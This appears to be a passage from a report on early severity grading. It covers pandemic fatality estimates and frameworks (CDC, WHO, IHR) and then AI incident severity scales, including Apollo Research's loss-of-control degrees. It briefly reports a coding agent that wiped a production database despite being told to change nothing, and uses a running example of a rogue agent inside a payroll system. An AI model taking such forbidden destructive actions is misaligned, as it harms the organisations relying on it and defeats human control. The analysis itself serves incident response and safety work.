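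The sevenfold gap between the estimates had limited importance because both fell in the lowest category of the US pandemic plans of the time, which covered fatality risks up to 0.1%. Earlier estimates had been much less useful because, as Lipsitch and colleagues note, they ranged from below the level of seasonal flu to around 1%, about half the level of the 1918 pandemic, and so could have justified either a modest response or a massive one. By contrast, whether Ebola was killing 60% or 90% of patients in West Africa in 2014 made little difference, because either figure called for a rapid and massive response.

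Actual influenza cases in 2009 far outnumbered the official counts. In *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009*, Reed, Angulo and colleagues (2009) estimated that the US had between 1.8 and 5.7 million cases by the end of July. Laboratories had confirmed 43,677 by then, or one for every 41 to 130 estimated cases.

Published fatality estimates consequently depended heavily on which level of the pyramid served as the denominator. Wong and colleagues (2013), in *Case fatality risk of influenza A (H1N1pdm09)*, reviewed 77 estimates from 50 studies:

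| Denominator | Lowest estimate, deaths per 100,000 | Highest estimate, deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory-confirmed cases | 0 | 13,500 |
| People with symptoms | 0 | 1,200 |
| Everyone infected | 1 | 10 |

Estimates varied most when the denominator was confirmed cases, although these sound like the most solid choice. The decision about whom to test varies by country and by week, even though the virus test means the same thing everywhere. Estimates per infection agreed to within a factor of ten, but they depend on finding people who never felt ill, and no validated blood test that could do this was widely available during the first wave in 2009.

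### COVID-19: two large errors in opposite directions

In early 2020, missed mild cases and deaths still to come were both distorting the figures. Verity, Okell and colleagues (2020), in *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019*, separated the effects using Chinese data up to 11 February:

| Calculation | Fatality |
|---|---|
| 1,023 deaths ÷ 44,672 laboratory-confirmed cases | 2.29% |
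| Corrected for deaths still to come | 3.67% |
| Also corrected for missed cases and age | 1.38% |
| Per infection | 0.66% |

Correcting only for the delay would have made an estimate of the risk per infection worse. The crude ratio was about 3.5 times too high as a measure of that risk, and the delay-corrected ratio was 5.6 times too high. Kobayashi, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating the Risk of Death from Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)*, give a more extreme example from Hubei, the province around Wuhan. On 14 February, the crude ratio there was 2.5%, and the estimate corrected only for delay was 18%, with an interval from 11% to 81%. That made the disease look as deadly as SARS. The correction was valid for confirmed cases, but most infected people were never confirmed.

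To estimate how many cases China had missed, Verity and colleagues assumed that people of every age were equally likely to catch the virus. An age group with few recorded cases for its size must then have had many undetected cases. Outside Wuhan, people aged 50–59 had the most recorded cases relative to their population, so the team treated that group as fully counted and scaled up the case counts for the other groups. They made a further correction for Wuhan, where the outbreak had quickly overwhelmed the health system.

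This method fails if many cases are missing even from the best-counted group. Moraga, Ketcheson and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the age- and gender-dependence of the severity and case fatality rates*, applied it to Spain, where the best-counted group was men aged 80 and over. They estimated 41% for those men, whereas Verity and colleagues had estimated 13.4% for everyone of that age in China. If Spain had found only half of the infections among these men, the figure would drop to 20.5%. Moraga and colleagues note that the strained health system may well have missed some infections, which would make their estimates upper bounds.

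The final step, from cases to infections, relied on repatriation flights. Governments tested people they had flown home from Wuhan whether or not they seemed ill. On six flights between 30 January and 1 February, 6 of 689 passengers tested positive, or 0.87%. If the same share of Wuhan's 11 million residents were infected, about 96,000 people had the virus at that time. With only six positive tests, the 95% interval for the infection rate runs from 0.32% to 1.9%, or about 35,000 to 209,000 people. The foreigners on the flights may also have had different contacts from other residents.

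Kobayashi and colleagues describe a similar analysis of 565 Japanese evacuees, eight of whom initially tested positive. That analysis implied that Wuhan had confirmed 9.2% of its infections, and hence that the risk per infection was about 0.5–0.7%. Five more evacuees then tested positive in quarantine. The estimate also depended on how long an infection stays detectable, because a swab misses people who have already cleared the virus. The original analysis assumed 7.5 days. With 13 infections, a detectable period of one to five days, and a test that catches 30–80% of infections, the estimated risk fell to between 0.02% and 0.27%. Testing everyone removed the bias toward severe cases, but the estimate still varied more than tenfold depending on assumptions about the test.

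Fatality estimates for COVID-19 patients outside mainland China also differed with how the cases were found. Verity and colleagues estimated a fatality ratio of 1.1% for patients who had travelled to mainland China, whom screening was likely to pick up even if their symptoms were mild. The estimate was 3.6% for patients who hadn't travelled there, whom doctors found through contact tracing or in hospital. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so chance could account for some of the gap.

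### A ship where everyone was tested

The count of infections on the cruise ship *Diamond Princess* was closer to complete. Japan quarantined the ship in early February 2020, after a passenger who had left it tested positive. Over the following month, all 3,711 people aboard were tested, and 712 were positive. The count included people with no symptoms as well as those in intensive care, so severity had almost no influence on the denominator.

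By mid-February there were 218 known infections on the ship, and 10 patients were critically ill. Kobayashi and colleagues assumed that one in five of the critically ill would die, which put the risk of death at about 1%, and they warned that more patients could deteriorate. The rough early estimate was quite good, since by 25 March ten people had died, or 1.4% of the 712 people infected.

Most of the passengers were 60 or older, so the ship's ratio can't be applied directly to a country. Verity and colleagues instead used their estimates for each age group to predict the deaths on board. They expected 2.8% of the infected, or about 20 people, to have died by 25 March, twice the actual number. They suggested that some mild infections on the repatriation flights may have been missed, which would make their own estimates too high, or that the passengers had better medical care than most patients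 in China. Eleven people were still in critical condition. If all of them had died, the ratio would have reached 2.9% and the discrepancy would have disappeared. Nearly all the infections on the ship had been counted, but with only ten deaths, the 95% interval for the ratio still ran from 0.7% to 2.6%.

### Following a small group from the start

Outbreaks rarely include a quarantined ship, but investigators can create a similar group. Lipsitch and colleagues recommend forward contact tracing, in which patients name healthy people they have met and investigators follow those people to see who becomes infected and what happens to them. People join the group while healthy, so severe illness can't be the reason for including them. The group can still become biased if investigators lose touch with some members, particularly if those who drop out are the healthiest or the sickest.

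The method requires staff and time when both are scarce. Lipsitch and colleagues report that hospitals with good resources and few cases had followed exposed health workers this way, but that this had not been routinely possible in the large West African Ebola outbreaks. Investigators also have to wait for the disease to run its course. Patients who died of COVID-19 died an average of 17.8 days after their first symptoms, and it had already taken time for them to become infected and develop symptoms.

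The lower the fatality rate, the more infected people investigators need to follow to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one death. They would need about 17 for a disease as deadly as SARS in Hong Kong, 450 at the 0.66% fatality rate estimated for COVID-19, and 15,000 at the 0.02% estimated for the 2009 influenza. If they follow contacts and one in ten becomes infected, they would need to follow ten times as many people.

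A smaller group is enough to rule out the worst possibilities. If 300 infected people have all recovered, the fatality risk is probably below 1%. In 2009 several countries, including the UK, did something similar, investigating their first few hundred cases in detail. Those investigations started from known cases, so they were more open to bias than following healthy contacts, but *Studies Needed to Address Public Health Challenges* reports that they let officials quickly conclude that most confirmed cases were relatively mild. Most countries then decided against drastic measures such as closing schools in advance.

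A small group is also more informative about the lower levels of the pyramid, where outcomes are common. For 1,000 people with symptoms, the 2009 estimates from Presanis and colleagues imply about 14 hospital admissions but only about a 38% chance of even one death. Investigators could therefore use the group to estimate the risk of hospital admission, then take the risk of death in hospital from ordinary records, which include far more deaths.

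Lipsitch and colleagues also suggest an easier step, recording where and how each case was found. AI incident teams could do this with almost no extra work by noting whether a report came from a complaint, an automatic alert, a random check or a search of old logs. If the incidents from random checks turn out much milder than those from complaints, the team knows that judging from complaints overstates the typical harm.

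The payroll company could form its own small group by thoroughly examining 60 of, say, 1,000 servers, chosen at random. If all 60 are clean, the agent has probably reached fewer than 5% of the servers. If the examination catches only half of intrusions, that limit rises to about 10%. But the harm, unlike infections, may be concentrated in one place. If a single server holds everyone's bank details, the sample has only a 6% chance of including it, so the company should examine that server first and use the random sample for the rest.

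## Pandemic severity frameworks: grading an outbreak before its outcome is known

In 2009 the World Health Organization graded influenza outbreaks in six phases, and the upper phases depended only on how far a virus had spread among people. Nishiura and colleagues record that WHO moved from Phase 3 to Phase 4 on 27 April and to Phase 5 on 29 April. WHO declared Phase 6, a pandemic, on 11 June. A mild virus that crossed enough borders could therefore reach Phase 6 and rank above a far deadlier one that stayed in a single country.

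Many people took Phase 6 as a statement about danger, and WHO had encouraged them to. An independent committee reviewed the response in WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011) and found that a WHO web page had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", although the official definition covered only spread. WHO had changed the wording without explanation, and critics suspected that it had loosened the definition to help vaccine manufacturers, some of whose contracts took effect at Phase 6. The committee found no evidence of commercial influence, and concluded that WHO had delayed Phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable.

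The phases also worked badly as instructions. Some countries with no cases started emergency measures when WHO declared a new phase, while countries the virus had reached early thought the declarations came too late. The committee listed the lack of a "consistent, measurable and understandable" description of severity among WHO's shortcomings.

### One number, five categories

The United States already had a severity scale. In February 2007 CDC introduced the Pandemic Severity Index, which it modelled on hurricane categories and based on the case-fatality ratio. CIDRAP News' *HHS ties pandemic mitigation advice to severity* (2007) gives the cut-offs:

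| Category | Case-fatality ratio | US deaths if 30% of people fall ill | Planned school closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.1% | Below 90,000 | Generally none |
| 2 | 0.1–0.5% | 90,000–450,000 | Up to 4 weeks, at local discretion |
| 3 | 0.5–1% | 450,000–900,000 | Up to 4 weeks, at local discretion |
| 4 | 1–2% | 900,000–1.8 million | Up to 12 weeks |
| 5 | 2% or more | 1.8 million or more | Up to 12 weeks |

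The death figures come from multiplying the number of people who fall ill by the fatality ratio. The US had about 300 million people, so a 30% illness rate means 90 million would fall ill. CDC put the 1957 and 1968 pandemics in Category 2 and the 1918 pandemic in Category 5.

The planners relied on the fatality ratio alone partly because investigators might be able to estimate it early from small clusters, when they would probably know little about the illness rate or the incubation period, according to *Interim Pre-pandemic Planning Guidance* (2007). The fatality ratio also affects the death toll more than the illness rate does, because it varies more between pandemics. But the same guidance says that officials might have very limited information about cases and deaths at the start.

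Early figures from the 2009 pandemic would have led the index to overstate its severity. The index would have put Mexico in Category 5 on 30 April, when its crude case fatality ratio was 7.2%, and the United States in Category 2 on 7 May, when its ratio was 0.3%. The later estimate of 0.048% among people with symptoms belongs in Category 1. Early estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and Categories 2 to 4 are too narrow for errors that large because the top of each range is only two to five times the bottom.

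The timing was also wrong, because under the guidance the CDC director would assign a category only after WHO had declared Phase 6, and CDC had to advise schools six weeks before that. On 1 May, with reports of 141 confirmed American cases, one death and worrying news from Mexico, CDC told communities with confirmed cases to consider closing their schools. By 5 May it had 403 cases, few of them severe, and told schools they did not need to close. Qualls, Levitt and colleagues (2017), whose *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* replaced the index, describe it as having had "limited usefulness" in 2009.

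### Two axes and two stages

Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2013) introduced the replacement, the Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework, in *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics*. The framework grades transmissibility (how easily the virus spreads) separately from clinical severity (how ill it makes people), since the number of deaths depends on both. A fatality ratio also does not measure worker absences or crowding in clinics, and an overall ratio can hide a high risk in one group.

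In the first weeks, officials sort whatever measures they have into "low-moderate" and "moderate-high". This places the outbreak in one of four quadrants:

- **A:** both transmissibility and severity are similar to those of seasonal influenza.
- **B:** the virus spreads more easily than seasonal influenza but is about as severe.
- **C:** it is more severe but spreads about as easily.
- **D:** it is both more severe and more transmissible.

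Once the data improve, officials score transmissibility from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 7, using the median where they have several measures.

| Measure | Dividing line in the first assessment | Lowest score in the refined assessment | Highest score in the refined assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Transmissibility* | | | |
| Share of a patient's household who fall ill | 20% | Up to 5% | 21% or more |
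| Share of a school who fall ill | 30% | Up to 20% | 36% or more |
| Share of a workplace or community who fall ill | 20% | Up to 10% | 25% or more |
| People infected by each patient when nobody is immune (R₀) | 1.8 | Up to 1.1 | 1.8 or more |
| Share of outpatient visits that are for flu-like illness | 10% | 1–3% | 13% or more |
| *Clinical severity* | | | |
| Deaths ÷ cases | 1% | Below 0.02% | Above 1% |
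| Hospital admissions ÷ cases | 10% | Below 0.5% | Above 7% |
| Deaths ÷ hospital admissions | 10% | Up to 3% | Above 18% |

The first assessment can also use laboratory evidence, such as genetic markers and animal experiments, which may be available before anyone has counted many patients.

For early assessments, Reed and colleagues set the dividing line for the fatality ratio at 1% to correct for ascertainment bias. This is ten times the middle of the refined assessment's scale, about 0.1%. They chose a factor of ten because the crude American ratio of 0.3% in 2009 turned out to be roughly ten times too high. An early ratio of 0.5% therefore counts as low-moderate, although a reliable ratio of 0.5% would be near the top of the refined scale.

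The first grade is therefore provisional, and officials issue it during an event expecting to revise it. Qualls and colleagues describe data as limited for the first three to four weeks, and expect a refined assessment to take four to eight weeks or longer. The quadrant can still guide some decisions. In quadrant C or D, officials might offer early treatment to everyone who is ill, whereas in B they might concentrate on slowing the spread and preparing for staff shortages.

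Past pandemics make the grades easier to interpret. CDC's planning scenarios pair each level with a historical example and estimate the deaths if nobody tried to slow the virus:

| Historical example | Quadrant | Share of people who fall ill | Case-fatality ratio | Possible US deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | A | 18% | 0.03% | 17,000 |
| 1968 | B | 22% | 0.05% | 35,000 |
| 1957 | B | 28% | 0.1% | 86,000 |
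| 1918 | D | 30% | 1.5% | 1.4 million |

### Placing the 2009 pandemic

The 2009 pandemic shows how the grading works, although nobody had the framework at the time.

1. **First assessment of severity.** The crude American ratio of 0.3% on 7 May is below the 1% line. But the framework uses the upper bound of the ratio, and with only two deaths the 95% interval reaches 1.1%. The hospital figures that followed were clearer. About 3% of Milwaukee's confirmed cases were in hospital, and about 4% of New York's hospital patients died, both well below 10%. Severity is therefore low-moderate.
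2. **First assessment of transmissibility.** About 13% of patients' household members fell ill, and R₀ was about 1.4. Both are below their dividing lines, so the outbreak belongs in quadrant A.
3. **Refined score for severity.** The fatality ratio of 0.02% scores 2, as does the 4.7% ratio of deaths to hospital admissions. The paper gives the share of cases in hospital as 0.05%, which would score 1. The other two ratios imply about 0.4%, so this is probably a misprint for 0.5%, which scores 2. The median is 2 either way.
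4. **Refined score for transmissibility.** The household figure and R₀ each score 3. So do the 20% of the community who fell ill and the 7% of outpatient visits that were for flu-like illness at the peak.

The pandemic's final scores were 2 for severity and 3 for transmissibility. Reed and colleagues also plotted three ordinary influenza seasons. The mild 2006–07 season is at the bottom left of their chart, and the 1918 pandemic is at the top right.

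A single point can conceal large differences between age groups. Under-18s scored 5 for transmissibility and 1 for severity, because 26% of them fell ill but only 0.005% of those patients died. People over 65 scored 2 for transmissibility and 4 for severity. An official deciding whether to close schools would need a different grade from one deciding how to protect care homes.

### Comparing a season with earlier ones

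WHO faced a harder problem because countries differ in their health systems and in how they collect data. Its solution, the Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment (PISA), launched in 2017 and compares each country's current data with that country's past data. *Establishing thresholds and parameters for pandemic influenza severity assessment, Australia* traces PISA to the 2011 review, which had identified the differences between countries as a major obstacle to measuring severity worldwide.

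WHO's *Pandemic influenza severity assessment (PISA)* (2024), the second edition, has four indicators: transmissibility, seriousness of disease, morbidity and mortality, and impact on health care capacity. The 2017 edition had a single impact indicator in place of the last two. A country chooses data to represent each indicator, uses previous years to set thresholds, and grades current activity on a scale from low to extraordinary. The 2017 edition also asked countries to rate their confidence in each grade as low, medium or high, so that readers could distinguish a "high" grade based on three hospitals from one based on three hundred.

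In *Implementing the World Health Organization Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment framework*, Pung and Lee (2019) used weekly data from eight hospitals, 50 clinics and the national laboratory in Singapore. They set alert thresholds at the 70th and 90th percentiles of the previous two years. About ten of those 104 weeks lie above the 90th percentile, so each measure would exceed its upper threshold in about five weeks a year even if nothing had changed. Pung and Lee averaged the percentile ranks of related measures, so noisy data from one clinic are less likely to raise the grade.

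A relative scale is reliable only if the years used to set its thresholds were typical. Influenza almost disappeared during the COVID-19 restrictions of 2020 and 2021, and thresholds based on those two years would make an ordinary winter look extraordinary. The grades also can't show that one country's normal winter is deadlier than another's. But staff use the system every year, as the 2011 review recommended, so they don't have to learn it during an emergency.

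### Reporting an event before grading it

Other countries need to hear about an outbreak before anyone can score it. The International Health Regulations, a legal agreement that binds almost every country, deal with this through a decision instrument in their Annex 2. Health officials who learn of an unusual event have 48 hours to answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
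2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of completing its assessment. This rule is an escalation trigger, a condition set in advance that requires responders to raise the level of response.

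None of the questions requires a fatality ratio. On 31 December 2019, the health authority in Wuhan reported 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause, seven of them severe. Nobody could have used those cases to estimate the risk of death, but the cluster was clearly unusual and plausibly serious, which is enough to answer yes to two of the questions.

For a few diseases, countries must notify WHO of even a single mild case, without first answering the questions they use to assess other outbreaks. *Future Pandemic Influenza Virus Detection Relies on the Existing Influenza Surveillance Systems* lists these diseases as smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. In April 2024, for example, the US notified WHO of a person in Texas who had caught H5N1 bird flu and whose only symptom was red eyes. The always-notify list has since become a model for AI rules,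 and Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) use it in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* to justify reporting some AI incidents before anyone has confirmed harm.

The trigger can be this sensitive because notification does not oblige anyone to close a school or a border. If the Texas case leads to no wider outbreak, a few officials will have spent some time on it. The 2011 review found Annex 2 more flexible and useful than the fixed list of diseases it replaced.

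### The pandemic emergency level

After a notification, WHO's director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern, after taking advice from a committee of experts. Until recently this was the only formal alarm in the Regulations, and it had only one level. WHO declared such an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. It called the disease a pandemic on 11 March. That word had no legal force under the Regulations, but many people took it as the real alarm.

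Amendments in force since 19 September 2025 add a "pandemic emergency" above the existing level. The event must already qualify as an international emergency, and a communicable disease must be the cause. In addition, all of these conditions must hold:

- The disease has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It has exceeded the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
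- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid and enhanced international action involving the whole of government and society.

The words "high risk" allow WHO to act before hospitals are full. The conditions also correct the main fault of the 2009 phases, which depended on spread alone. The 2009 virus would have easily met the first condition, and the argument would have been about the second. The amendments don't attach a number to any condition, so the level still depends on judgment. They also don't bind the United States, which rejected them in July 2025.

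### False precision

A numbered grade can look more exact than the evidence behind it. In 2007, CDC put the 1968 pandemic in Category 2, but the fatality ratio in its 2017 scenario for that pandemic, 0.05%, would put it in Category 1. If estimates made decades after a pandemic can place it in different categories, a category assigned in the third week of an outbreak deserves little trust.

The two-stage framework is less vulnerable to errors in early fatality estimates because its first stage makes only coarse distinctions. For COVID-19 in China, the old index would have put the crude case fatality ratio of 2.29% and the delay-corrected 3.67% in Category 5, but the fully corrected 1.38% in Category 4. All three are above 1%, so the two-stage framework rates them moderate-high in its first assessment and 7 in its refined one. Most early estimates of R₀ were above 2, which places COVID-19 in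 quadrant D with the 1918 pandemic. Although the framework was designed for influenza, anyone applying it to COVID-19 could have reached that grade a month before WHO called the outbreak a pandemic.

The tool still gives some false precision when its three severity scores match, because the scores are not independent. The ratio of deaths to hospital admissions is the fatality ratio divided by the hospitalisation ratio. The tool is least safe for a disease like SARS, because its tenfold allowance for missed mild cases could make such a disease look milder than it is. Suppose laboratories find nearly every case of a new disease, but most of the deaths are still to come. The crude fatality ratio might be 0.8% when the true risk is 3%, and the first assessment would rate the disease low-moderate. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly account for late deaths, but argue that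 missed mild cases matter more for influenza.

### Political delay

An accurate grade doesn't help if officials hesitate to act on it. WHO's emergency committee on COVID-19 was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and it did not recommend declaring an emergency until a week later. In that week WHO's count of confirmed cases rose from 581 to 7,818, partly because China was testing more people. In July 2022 most members of the committee on mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, opposed declaring an emergency, but the director-general declared one anyway.

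Fixed triggers like Annex 2 leave officials less room to hesitate over the first report, but they don't remove the incentive to stay quiet. Under the fourth question, a higher risk of trade restrictions strengthens a country's duty to report, but it also means the country has more to lose by reporting. WHO learned of the Wuhan cluster from a public statement, asked China about it on 1 January, and received details on 3 January. WHO's review committee had already called the lack of enforceable sanctions the most important structural weakness in the Regulations, and had found that some national contact points lacked the authority to report promptly.

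### Alarm fatigue

If officials raise the alarm too often, people may stop responding. The 2007 guidance warned of "intervention fatigue", in which measures that start too early cause hardship without benefit and the public gradually stops following them. After the 2009 pandemic, critics accused WHO of over-reacting. They could point to about 16,000 laboratory-confirmed deaths worldwide by February 2010, but *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* calls these the "tip of the iceberg", because most people who die of influenza never have a positive test.

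The review committee replied that critics should judge WHO by what it knew at the time. In one study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died. In August 2009 a US presidential advisory council was still describing a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths; the later estimate was about 12,000. Governments had to order vaccine before they knew how severe the pandemic would be. That is a good defence of the early caution, but it doesn't excuse WHO for ending its routine press conferences on the pandemic after declaring Phase 6. The committee called this ill-advised, and it left WHO with fewer chances to explain that the disease was proving milder than people had feared.

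Some evidence suggests that the public tolerates a single precaution well. Qualls and colleagues cite a poll of 523 American parents whose child's school or childcare centre had closed temporarily in 2009. Ninety per cent agreed with the decision, and only 3% called the closure a major problem. The poll doesn't show whether parents would accept repeated closures for outbreaks that never came.

CDC reversed its advice on schools within four days, but some health departments struggled to explain the change to communities that had already closed their schools or were about to. Qualls and colleagues advise officials to be ready to explain that early guidance may change as the severity becomes clearer. A review date on the first announcement would help, because people would expect a revision and be less likely to take it as an admission of error.

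## AI incident severity scales: what they measure and when

The main severity scales for AI incidents have only one stage, whereas the CDC's pandemic framework uses a coarse grade in the first weeks of an outbreak and a finer one later. Their designers mostly wanted to sort past incidents, compare imagined ones, or give regulators a shared vocabulary, so the AI scales work poorly for an incident that is still unfolding. If the payroll company applied them on Friday night, each would produce a different result.

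### The OECD's ladder

The OECD adds three graver terms to hazard and incident:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | Could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | Could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster |
| AI incident | Has led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
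| Serious AI incident | Has led to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm of the other kinds |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope |

Responders can use the two hazard terms on day one, because the terms require only plausible harm. techUK, a British trade association, reproduces the definition of a serious hazard. It would cover an unknown agent inside a system that pays 200,000 people, but the bar is so low that it would also cover most intrusions into large companies.

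The terms form two separate scales, one for potential harm and one for realised harm, which can mislead people during an event. Suppose the payroll company reports a serious hazard on Friday, then finds on Saturday that one employee has lost $300. The event is now an AI incident. If the company replaces the first label with the second, it drops the word "serious" even though the situation has got worse. The company should report both labels, because both apply.

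The word "serious" also has no agreed numerical threshold. The OECD kept its definitions flexible so that each jurisdiction could decide what to cover, and legislators have since chosen very different thresholds.

### CSET's framework

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out CSET's method for deciding whether AI harm occurred at all. A person, organisation, place or thing must have suffered harm or faced a reasonable probability of it, and an AI system's behaviour must be directly linked to that harm. A driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 does not count, because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check.

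CSET gives the example of a self-driving car whose software makes the same mistake, running a red light, in three situations. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is a "harm issue", CSET's term for potential harm, because the same failure could injure someone another day.

The framework also separates tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or distress. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and failed to broadcast the play. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this was an inconvenience or caused the fans or the referee emotional distress. The version CSET built for the AI Incident Database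 does not distinguish intangible harm that happened from intangible harm that might have happened.

Hoffmann and Frase left severity to future work, but CSET's previous taxonomy had graded it on five levels. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page shows the results for 100 incidents: 46 negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate, 6 severe and 16 unclear, which leaves at most one for the top level, critical. The definitions count near misses as well as actual harm. "Severe", for example, includes cases where a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", so a fatal crash and a near miss can get the same grade. Including near misses probably explains how annotators could grade most of the incidents even though they couldn't tell whether harm had occurred in 44 of them.

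At least one of the grades appears to be wrong. Eight of the incidents involved deaths, and the definitions put any death at severe or above, but at most seven incidents have those grades.

### The MIT tracker's five levels

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate incidents from the AI Incident Database. Each incident gets a separate rating for each kind of harm, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. The original ten categories were physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. The tracker has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge or beliefs), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

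MIT FutureTech, a research group at the university, gives numerical thresholds in a version of the scale written for experts forecasting AI harm. These are four of its ten categories:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None or minor injuries | Below $10,000 | None or brief local disruption | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
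| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Moderate to significant local disruption | Up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Regional disruption or failure of a critical service | Up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Regional to national collapse | More than 1 million people |
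| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Continental to global collapse | Global loss of privacy |

The middle levels for financial loss each span a factor of 100, compared with a factor of two to five for the categories in the 2007 pandemic index. This width suits early estimates, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 20 will usually move the rating by one level at most. Other parts of the scale are less well designed. No level covers a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, and an attack that kills 200 people gets the same rating as one that kills 900,000.

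The tracker mainly measures harm that someone has already reported. Its level 1 includes incidents with no reported harm of the relevant type, so an early rating of 1 could mean that nothing happened or that nobody has looked. On Friday night the payroll incident would be at level 1 in every category. If the agent turned out to have copied all 200,000 people's records, the incident's privacy rating would rise to level 3. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes a version of the data with ratings of direct, indirect and inferred severity for each of ten harms, or 30 ratings per incident. The inferred ratings go beyond the harm recorded as direct or indirect, but they still depend on what the reports contain.

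### Apollo Research's degrees of lost control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposed a scale for one kind of event, in which people lose control of an AI system. It has three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but containment is possible, perhaps at great cost.
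- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

The degree depends on severity, meaning how many people the event affects and how badly, and on persistence, meaning how hard the event is to interrupt. Interrupting it means stopping the AI system from doing more harm and stopping any harmful process it has already started. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. The payroll company could assess persistence on day one, since fraud using the published bank details would continue after the agent was stopped.

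To place examples on the scale, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to cost. They converted each cost into a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The scale is logarithmic, so a $1 million loss scores 41, while the top score of 100 corresponds to $550 trillion. Deviation ends at a score of 62, or $1.4 billion, which is the inflation-adjusted threshold that a 2011 US government assessment used for a national-level cyberattack on data. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes and for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so the boundary could reasonably have been much lower.

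Stix and colleagues used the same cost for severity and persistence, so the examples do not test whether the two measures give different information. All 12 scenarios cost at least $30 billion, so none falls in the "deviation" category, where most real incidents would belong. They mention one such incident, in which a coding agent wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing. For an incident responder, the two questions about persistence are more useful than the score.

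### What each scale offers on day one

| Scale | Harm it grades | Usable on day one? | Provisional rating or range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD ladder | Realised and potential, under separate terms | Yes, for hazards | Neither |
| CSET framework | Realised and potential, without a severity grade | Yes, to classify the event | Neither |
| CSET's earlier five levels | Realised and nearly realised, in one grade | Roughly | Only "unclear/unknown" |
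| MIT tracker | Mainly reported harm | Only as a minimum | No range, but it records confidence in the analysis |
| Apollo's degrees | Outcomes of imagined scenarios | Persistence yes, cost rarely | No provisional rating, but some costs have error bars |

Users could add ranges to a severity scale without redesigning it. MIT FutureTech asked its forecasters to divide 100 points among the five levels, and responders could do the same. The payroll company might put 60 points on negligible, 25 on minor and 15 on substantial, then move points as the search continues. Responders could borrow a limit from Mengesha and colleagues' method for estimating harm trends, which gives no estimate if experts' plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100. On the MIT scale, a loss estimate within that limit usually covers no more than two neighbouring levels, so "minor to substantial" would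 be a usable early rating.

### How far raters agree

A scale is useful in an emergency only if two people with the same evidence would give similar ratings. In a pilot study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) had two reviewers independently rate ten incidents for ten kinds of harm, giving 100 pairs of severity ratings. It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

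κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the two ratings) ÷ (average squared gap expected by chance)

The reviewers' kappa was 0.31, which is usually labeled "fair" agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so a score of 0.31 means their squared disagreements averaged 69% of the level expected by chance.

Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree. Suppose two reviewers both give level 1 to 90 harms out of 100. For the remaining ten, one gives level 1 and the other level 2, and each reviewer gives the higher level five times. They agree 90% of the time, but kappa is slightly below zero because they never give level 2 to the same harm. A similar effect could have lowered the kappa of 0.31, since most incidents involve only a few of the ten harms. That figure is also imprecise because it comes from only ten incidents.

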